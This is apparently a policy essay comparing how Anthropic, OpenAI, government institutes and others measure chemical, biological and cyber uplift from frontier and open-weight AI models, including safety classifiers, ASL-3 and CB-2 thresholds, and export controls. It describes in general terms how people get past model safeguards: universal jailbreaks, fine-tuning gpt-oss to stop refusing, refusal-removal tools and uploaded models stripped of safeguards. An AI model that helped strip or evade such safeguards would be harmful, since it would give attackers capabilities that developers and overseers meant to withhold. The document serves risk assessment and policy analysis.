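The internet group's plans scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those of Sonnet 4's users and 63% for those of Opus 4's users. Anthropic divided each model group's score by the internet group's score and called the result uplift. Deloitte's updated grading scheme also gave a figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested in an earlier round. The table lists these ratios beside the results of another test in the same system card, a set of 33 questions about biological weapons.

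| Model | Plan score relative to internet group | Questions answered better than experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | 18 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 17 of 33 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 17 of 33 |

Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tied on the knowledge test, but Opus 4 improved people's plans far more in the human trial. The equal scores therefore did not mean equal uplift, at least for written plans. However, Anthropic considers the test scores unreliable because people graded the answers by hand, and the Sonnet 4 group in the trial used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the final one. Still, this is one of the few public cases in which the same company measured two models on both a knowledge test and a human trial.

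The trial measured the quality of plans, not the chance of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so nobody in any group seems to have produced a plan that would have worked. Anthropic calls such written exercises much weaker than real-world evidence because they leave out manual skill, access to materials and an attacker's persistence.

### Why Anthropic raised its protections

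Before the trial, Anthropic decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, but Anthropic concluded that this was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3.

This was reasonable given the size of the groups. Anthropic reports the two averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8.

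A more basic fault is that the upper threshold, a fivefold ratio, could not be reached. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, points out that five times the baseline score of 25% is 125%. Even if everyone using Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, because that would require a score of 105%. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model had crossed the upper threshold.

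Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology planning exercises, for which Anthropic had set 0.8 as the threshold for evidence of ASL-3. Deloitte's red-teamers found substantially increased risk in some steps toward a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

The 0.83 was the best of five attempts. On a different test, of creative biology, Anthropic preferred the average score to the best of 30 attempts because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on that test and scored 0.81 with the best of 30. Using the best attempt is defensible when the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but it makes the 0.83 a poor estimate of what a novice would get.

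Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* acknowledges the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter standard, but its policy allowed it to apply the standard anyway. Anthropic added classifiers to block a narrow class of CBRN requests, a bounty for people who found ways past them, and more than 100 security controls intended mainly to stop outsiders from stealing the model's parameters. It designed the safeguards to stop universal jailbreaks that could help with a whole weapons project and did not try to block every commonly available fact.

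Anthropic was probably right to raise protections before it had proof that they were needed. The main drawbacks were some blocked questions and extra computing, whereas waiting for a definitive trial would have meant either delaying the model for months or releasing it with weaker protection. But ASL-3 then covered both models that Anthropic knew to be dangerous and models that it could not rule out as dangerous, so two ASL-3 models could provide very different amounts of uplift.

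### CB-1 and CB-2

By June 2026 Anthropic was using two categories for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model falls under CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model falls under CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

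In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic treats the underlying model as CB-1 but not CB-2, though it says it can't say with full confidence whether the model passes the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic had not ruled out CB-1 for earlier, weaker models, so it would need compelling evidence to rule it out for this one.

The CB-2 judgment was closer, and Anthropic describes it as much less clear than for previous models. It expects that Mythos 5 can speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That is uplift in the ordinary sense, for the attackers who could do the most damage. Anthropic still rated Mythos 5 below CB-2 because the threshold depends on whether a model can replace rare experts. A hypothetical team whose chance of success rises from 20% to 40% has gained a lot from the model, even if it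 still needs all its specialists.

Anthropic often rates a weaker model by comparing it with a stronger one. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) concludes that the model doesn't extend the company's capability frontier, the best that any of its models can do. Anthropic concluded the same about Claude Sonnet 5. If the strongest model is below CB-2, a model that is weaker in every relevant way must be below it too. This reasoning is sound and saves a lot of testing, but it requires knowing which model is weaker, and the Mythos 5 results show that test scores aren't always enough to determine that.

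### The evidence on Mythos 5

The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to devise a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better and more feasible plans than all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

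Anthropic takes this as a sign that Mythos 5 removed the specialists' advantage. It may have, but no team worked without the model, so nobody knows how large the advantage would have been. With only three teams on each side, chance could have hidden a real difference. Each biologist also had a dedicated expert to help get the best results from the model, help that many attackers would lack.

In a second exercise, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack. Each had a biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled in using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found at least one critical gap in every plan. The system card mentions no comparison group, so the uplift is what participants believed they had gained. In the wet-lab trial, the internet group's confidence in AI grew even though the main result showed no detectable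 benefit.

In the chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model, and a comparison group of three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the comparison group and says most ratings of the model's help were moderate, but it doesn't give either group's scores. The model's arithmetic and chemical notation needed checking, and it presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones.

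Biological red-teamers found a similar mixture. They described the model as a force multiplier for experts, who got more from it than less skilled users did, and several said it gave help that few people could provide on demand. But it tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, underestimated how small failures compound over a long project, and sometimes identified a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. In a long project, such as the twenty-step example, these errors would reduce the chance of success.

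Deloitte's panel judged Mythos 5 more capable overall than Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had released to a limited group in April, and Anthropic found significant gains across its chemical and biological tests. Anthropic's automated tests alone would have given a misleading comparison. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. On one of the long virology exercises, Mythos 5 scored slightly lower (0.77 against 0.81), apparently because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks.

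A test from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, shows where some of those gains were. Models had to predict whether modified versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. Every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat the reference program using reasoning alone, so a pass-or-fail score would rate them equally. Dyno and Anthropic also ran a version that let models learn from potentially misleading data about a different type of the virus. The earlier models' predictions became worse, while Mythos 5's stayed about as good. Anthropic interprets this as better scientific judgment, which would be valuable in real research.

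Anthropic decided against rating Mythos 5 as CB-2, mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that experts considered new and tended to follow a user's plan instead of challenging it. Nobody built or tested the biological designs. The company rated the catastrophic risk from the model as low, but higher than for any previous model.

An upgraded model, Mythos 5.1, followed in September 2026. Anthropic gave it the same rating, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards on its public version. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspect that an automated test of RNA sequence design understated the model's ability,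 because they estimate that the people who set the human standard had two to ten times the resources given to the model. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities.

The objection about resources is easy to address, since running the model for longer costs little. The number of experts matters more, because when a rating depends on whether reviewers find an idea "genuinely novel", three different chemists could plausibly have reached a different result.

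### The rewritten CB-2 threshold

Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 before releasing Mythos 5, and calls the change a clarification. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, the earlier definition covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and deploy weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* traces the new wording, about substituting for specialists, to version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Opus 4.8 system card discussed it on 28 May 2026, 12 days before the Mythos 5 release.

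The effect on the rating could be large. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

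That worry seems justified. A model that materially raises an expert team's chances almost has to count as significant help, so Mythos 5 might well have crossed the old threshold. This is uncertain because the old definition also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19, while the new one requires only the potential for catastrophic harm. The change made the test stricter about the kind of help and looser about the scale of the damage, so CB-2 judgments from April and June rest on different criteria.

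### Fable 5's biology restrictions

Anthropic based its safeguards on more than the CB-2 rating. It launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detected one in Anthropic's apps, the system passed the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it went beyond its older, narrower classifiers because well-resourced attackers might seek help with high-risk research and because models had become better at completing real scientific tasks.

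Passing a dangerous question to Opus 4.8 reduces risk only if Opus 4.8 gives less useful help than the original model would. Anthropic's tests support that, though Opus 4.8 scored only nine points lower on the Virology Capabilities Test (47% against 56%). Opus 4.8 also has its own classifiers for the most dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update on 7 August that cut the number of biology questions redirected to another model by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and most school or university biology. The system still redirects questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, by then to Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research as a result, and it is opening a separate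 way for vetted scientists to get access.

This makes public comparisons with Fable 5 easy to misread. Someone who asks it a virology question may get an answer from Opus and conclude that Fable 5 is no better than its rivals. That may be true of the answers the public can get, but an attacker who stole Fable 5 or found a universal jailbreak might gain more from it than from a rival model.

Anthropic justifies the restrictions by saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Supporting this claim about marginal risk requires a comparison with other companies' models. The chemical and biological tests in the system card compare Mythos 5 with internet users, human experts, specialised software and earlier Claude models. The results support the claim that Mythos 5 is more capable than earlier Claude models, but they do not show how much it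 adds to what OpenAI's or Google's best models already provide.

### OpenAI's "High" rating and the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI rates models under its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in biological and chemical capability if it gives novices with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. The company first applied the rating in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system met the definition.

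The rating now covers models of quite different strength. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family as High: Sol (the flagship), Terra (a cheaper model) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a fast classifier scans conversations with all three, but only Sol and Terra have a second one, which monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another model checks it. OpenAI evidently does not treat the three as equally dangerous. Like Anthropic, it reserves some biological capability for vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model based on GPT-5.5 that only approved research organisations can use.

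SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the likely launch version and a "railfree" version, which had no external safeguards and had not learned to refuse. Tests of the railfree version measure what the model could do for someone who had removed every protection, without the distortion that refusals cause. They are therefore suited to judging the model's capability, but not what an ordinary user would receive.

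Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test when SecureBio ran it without Codex, OpenAI's software that lets a model use tools to work through tasks. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 52%. On World-Class Bio, which tests rare expert knowledge in advanced bioengineering, the guardrail-free Sol scored 68.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.7%.

On the virology result alone, the two models would probably look equal. With 322 questions, the sampling error on a score of 54% is about five points in either direction, so a two-point gain could easily be noise. The larger gain is better evidence of improvement, although some of it could also come from differences in setup, and neither result measures uplift.

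### Comparing ratings between companies

The evidence does not show that Sol and Mythos 5 pose the same biological risk, even though Sol's 54% is close to Mythos 5's 56%, and OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 describe similar dangers.

OpenAI and Anthropic measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's April 2025 definition of High compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for Opus 4 used the tools available in 2023, when people already had GPT-4. The same model would give a novice more uplift over the 2021 tools, so it could meet OpenAI's threshold and miss Anthropic's even if both companies agreed about what it can do. Anthropic's threshold also includes deploying a weapon, which is often a separate and difficult problem, as Aum Shinrikyo's failure with sarin showed.

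The evidence differs even more. Anthropic ran its own virology test on an early version of Mythos 5 without safeguards, while SecureBio tested a version of Sol close to the final one. Differences in prompting and software could change the scores by more than two points. Anthropic's decision on CB-2 also relied on teams of biologists, red-teamers and Dyno's unpublished data. No results for Sol on the same exercises are public, so it is unclear whether Sol would fall below CB-2.

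A bigger problem is that both companies have assigned the lower ratings when they could not rule out serious help to novices. Such a rating can apply to a model just capable enough to raise doubt or to one far past the threshold. At Anthropic, the precautionary protections introduced for Opus 4 now apply to Mythos-class models that the company places near the border of CB-2. A shared rating therefore gives little information about how close two models are in capability.

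The ratings are of some use for comparison. A model rated High and a model rated CB-1 both need strong safeguards against novices seeking known weapons, and a government could reasonably require them for both. Comparisons within one company are more useful, because the same testers often repeat the same exercise. Even then, evaluators have to read the answers as well as score them, as Mythos 5's lower virology scores show.

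A fair comparison between companies would require one outside group to test both models without safeguards. SecureBio is an obvious candidate, since it follows a published standard for independent assessments and has released some of its reports separately from the developers. It would be good for Anthropic to give such a group the same access to its Mythos models.

Even then, nobody could test the whole path to a weapon, as Steph Guerra of RAND notes in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. In the same article, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman says there is no scientific consensus yet on how much risk AI poses in biology.

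### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests

Developers publish much less about the other CBRN fields. For Opus 4, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. *Claude 4 You* quotes Anthropic as saying that its ASL-3 safeguards at first covered only biological weapons, which it believed accounted for the vast majority of the risk. By Mythos 5, Anthropic was running chemical trials and red-team exercises, and it published their general findings without the scores.

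The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under a partnership since February 2024. It gives Anthropic only high-level measures and guidance, and Anthropic publishes none of the results. Neither of Anthropic's CB categories covers nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists nuclear and radiological risk as a subject for further research and has no High threshold for it.

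Anthropic also withholds some biological thresholds and results, though it shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is redacted to remove company secrets, unfinished analysis and information that could help attackers.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of where a model helped with a nuclear weapon could itself be dangerous. But developers could publish the number of participants, the comparison group and whether the model crossed a threshold without revealing any answers. The lack of radiological results is especially unfortunate because Amazon's four-field study found material uplift only in that field. Outsiders currently have almost no basis for judging whether two companies' models are equally dangerous in the radiological or nuclear field.

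## The release of gpt-oss and other open-weight models

Ratings such as High and CB-1 reduce risk by triggering safeguards, but a developer that publishes a model's parameters, or weights, cannot keep most safeguards in place. Before release, it has to judge whether the model is safe enough for anyone to have without them. OpenAI made that judgment in August 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, partly by comparing the larger one with its own o3 and with existing open models. The comparison was more careful than most, and the release seems to have been defensible. But the limited dangerous ability of gpt-oss was a better reason to release it than the similar ability of other models.

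### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the wrong version, because an attacker can retrain the model. Their team at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and then to perform as well as it could in biology and cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

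Four of the biology tests covered tacit knowledge, errors in laboratory procedures, troubleshooting, and long written answers about biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. SecureBio supplied four more tests, including the part of the Virology Capabilities Test that needs no images. gpt-oss and o3 had about the same average score on these four.

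The open-weight models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all Chinese. The retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly higher than DeepSeek on laboratory procedures, and clearly higher than all three on troubleshooting. It was not clearly different from any of the three on the written answers. On SecureBio's tests, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek on average. SecureBio did not include the other two because they came out too late.

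The cyber results were weaker. The extra training barely improved gpt-oss on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model still scored below o3 on every cyber test. On five simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero unless it had hints.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts could make up for low skill. They used the formula

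share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. With α = 1 this is the formula for independent tries. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private computer could afford that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert its defenders.

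OpenAI's team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They judged the marginal risk small because of both the model's absolute ability and its ability relative to other open models. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

### How much the match was worth

Equal performance with an available open model supports the claim that a new model adds little risk only if the testers drew out both models' abilities equally well, the tests could still separate strong models from weak ones, and the open model's own risk was acceptable. The gpt-oss study meets the first condition fairly well and the second less well, and it largely leaves open whether the existing open models' risks were acceptable.

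OpenAI retrained its own model but not the open rivals, so it probably understated what the rivals could do. This error is a cautious one, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. In a fairer comparison, between the ordinary gpt-oss without web browsing and the ordinary rivals, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

The study may still have missed some of gpt-oss's ability. The extra training dataset was fairly small, and the software around the model was simple. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and its team did not test the effect of adding it back. Two models with the same best score can differ in how easily people can retrain or run them, which the scores do not measure.

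The tests differed in how well they could separate models. On the written answers, where all the open models were close, extra training took gpt-oss past the experts' score of about 20%. On the troubleshooting test, both the ordinary and retrained versions of gpt-oss beat all the open rivals by a statistically significant margin, which contradicts the claim of a match. Biologists wrote that test from procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, so it seems the best of the four for predicting practical help. One test of 52 questions is not conclusive, but it should count for more than a tie on questions that most models handle well.

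The simulated networks had the opposite problem. Every model failed them, so the results cannot show which model is stronger. They are still evidence about absolute ability, because a model that cannot complete even an easy simulated attack without hints is unlikely to carry out a hard one alone.

Measuring the rival models does not establish whether they were acceptable. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) had released their models without OpenAI's approval, so their availability does not show whether releasing them was wise. The comparison with o3 is more useful, since OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. But o3 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor users, and it had outscored most virologists at troubleshooting. If the threshold for High was too lenient, OpenAI repeated the mistake with gpt-oss, whose users it could not monitor.

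Later evidence mostly supports OpenAI's decision. Novices in the wet-lab trial had models that were probably stronger than gpt-oss, with safety classifiers off, and the trial found no large effect. This supports the absolute part of the argument, which would hold even if DeepSeek and the others had never released anything. The relative part is a riskier precedent. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that each release in a series could pass the relative test while overall danger rises.

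### Why the weights can become more dangerous

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that publishing the weights permanently gives up all of these options. A developer who later finds a dangerous ability can publish a warning or a safer version, but existing copies of the original keep working.

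People can also make the weights more capable after release by training them further, connecting them to better software, or combining them with other models. Even thorough testing before release therefore gives something closer to a lower limit on what people will eventually get from the weights.

According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai said that its GLM-5.3 model used the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that every gain came from later training. GLM-5.2 had scored between 21% and 24% when government institutes ran ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Part of the gap may come from different test conditions, and few outsiders have Z.ai's skills, data or computers. Still, anyone who judged the GLM-5.2 weights by their June score would have missed much of what further training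 could add.

OpenAI's extra cyber training barely improved gpt-oss, which had already been through extensive general training. The room for improvement evidently varies a lot between models, and the only obvious way to measure it is to try improving them. This further weakens a matched comparison, because two open models that perform equally at release may improve by very different amounts after other people have worked on them for a year.

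### The American evaluations

In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put this open model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some unpublished ones. On those, the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's scores show how the choice of test can produce either a tie or a wide gap.

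| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hard security challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |

To combine the tests, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who sit papers of different difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

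P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times as high. By this formula, GPT-5.5 has a 99.9% chance of completing a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes 98% of the time, and a 61% chance of completing one that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes 10% of the time. A tester would see a tie on the easier task and a clear gap on the harder one, even though the difference in ability is the same.

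DeepSeek V4 Pro outscored Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, although its overall score was about 200 points lower. An overall lag of eight months therefore does not mean the same lag on every dangerous task.

Chinese open models kept improving. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. By July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2, and about level in cyber with Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The gap depended on the subject, even when the tester and model were the same.

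CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. The test measured how willing the models were to answer and how detailed their answers were, not whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't estimate biological uplift. CAISI did not test versions with the built-in refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The refusal rate matters much less than the model's underlying ability when someone runs the weights on their own hardware.

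### The four-to-seven-month cyber gap

In a July study, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the long attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

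The estimate suggests how long defenders have after a new ability appears in closed models before it appears in models that nobody can control. AISI warns that its testers made no special effort to get the best from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. It also treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The study covers only cyber capability, and AISI states that it supports no conclusions about other capabilities, so it doesn't show that open models are also four to seven months behind in biology.

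An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be far weaker. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and in CAISI's tests it scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. If closed models improve in bursts, an open model can fall far behind within a few months, or catch up quickly when their progress slows.

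The joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month shows that a single success can hide a large gap in typical performance. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

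With only ten runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%, so the ratio between the models is uncertain. The ExploitBench results are less uncertain. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so even a complete run shows only that a model can attack a small, weakly protected system once it has a way in.

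Open-weight models can cost less to run. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. For tasks the weaker model can complete, an attacker could therefore use it to run many more attacks on the same budget.

### GLM-5.3 and the choice of test

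By August the gap had become harder to describe with one figure. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find software flaws, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. But GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 tasks in a six-hour test of building attacks, compared with 247. A government that looked only at CyberGym would conclude that restrictions on Mythos 5 no longer served a purpose, the opposite of what it would conclude from the other two tests.

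Outside testers also disagreed. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. The US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by about four months. GLM-5.3 and Mythos may have nearly tied in Anthropic's test because both struggled with most of the tasks. Low scores can hide differences between models, as high scores can.

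Open models came first in a test by the Israeli firm A Security, which planted flaws in specially built web applications and had seven models look for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run. Each set of applications had 14 flaws, so DeepSeek's lead was about one flaw per set. The models also worked inside A Security's own attack software, which may suit some better than others. The result is good evidence that open models can find flaws of this kind cheaply, but it does little to show that they are the more dangerous models overall.

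Z.ai evidently thought the risk was real. It held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but critics quoted by Baptista and Chen said that these safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. The two-week delay gives software maintainers some time to fix flaws that Z.ai reports to them, but it does little about flaws that users of the model will find later.

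### Export controls and recall

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to have a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. A similar order could not recall the published weights of gpt-oss. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work for open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest is the moment before publication, when one company still holds the files. After that, a government would have to reach everyone with a copy, including people outside its jurisdiction.

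The developer of an open-weight model might not know who its users are. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

China has begun to address cyber capabilities before models are released. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber ability of theirs. The effect of reducing a model's ability should last longer than that of training it to refuse, because removing the refusals does not restore a missing skill. Someone with enough data and computing power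 might still train the skill back in.

These restrictions make defenders' work harder. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in July 2026, the company used a Chinese model to fight the attack because the guardrails on American models obstructed its response. Attackers benefit from open models too. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That proves misuse but not uplift, since the hackers might have done the same with another tool.

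### The Hugging Face removal

Hugging Face can at least make a model harder to find. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had removed the safeguards and marketed it for offensive cyber work. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the same uploader still had another GLM-5.3 version without safeguards on the site, behind a form that users had to accept. Models that other uploaders advertised for cyberattacks also stayed up. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, and many remained in November.

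Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. A model that answers every request may not have been designed for any of those purposes, even if it can do all of them. This could explain why Hugging Face removed one version and kept the other, but the company did not answer questions about its reasons. If that is the explanation, the rule depends more on how an uploader describes a model than on what the model can do, and an uploader can get around it by choosing a less provocative name.

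Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thought that offering unprotected models to everyone was different. Woodward seems right, because ease of access affects how many people try. The security company ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads of such models in 30 days. Many of those downloads must be harmless or automated, so the figure does not measure the number of attackers, but it does show that unprotected models are very easy to find.

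Taking down a file does not remove the copies people have already made. In November, Hugging Face disabled five models that contained hidden malware, a much clearer breach than missing safeguards. By then people had downloaded them 2,428 times, and one copy was still available on another platform, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

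## Finding the Mythos vulnerabilities with smaller models

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Within days the security firm AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognise some of the same flaws. AISLE had given those models the faulty code and had not required them to build a working attack, but sceptics widely cited the result as proof that the restriction was pointless.

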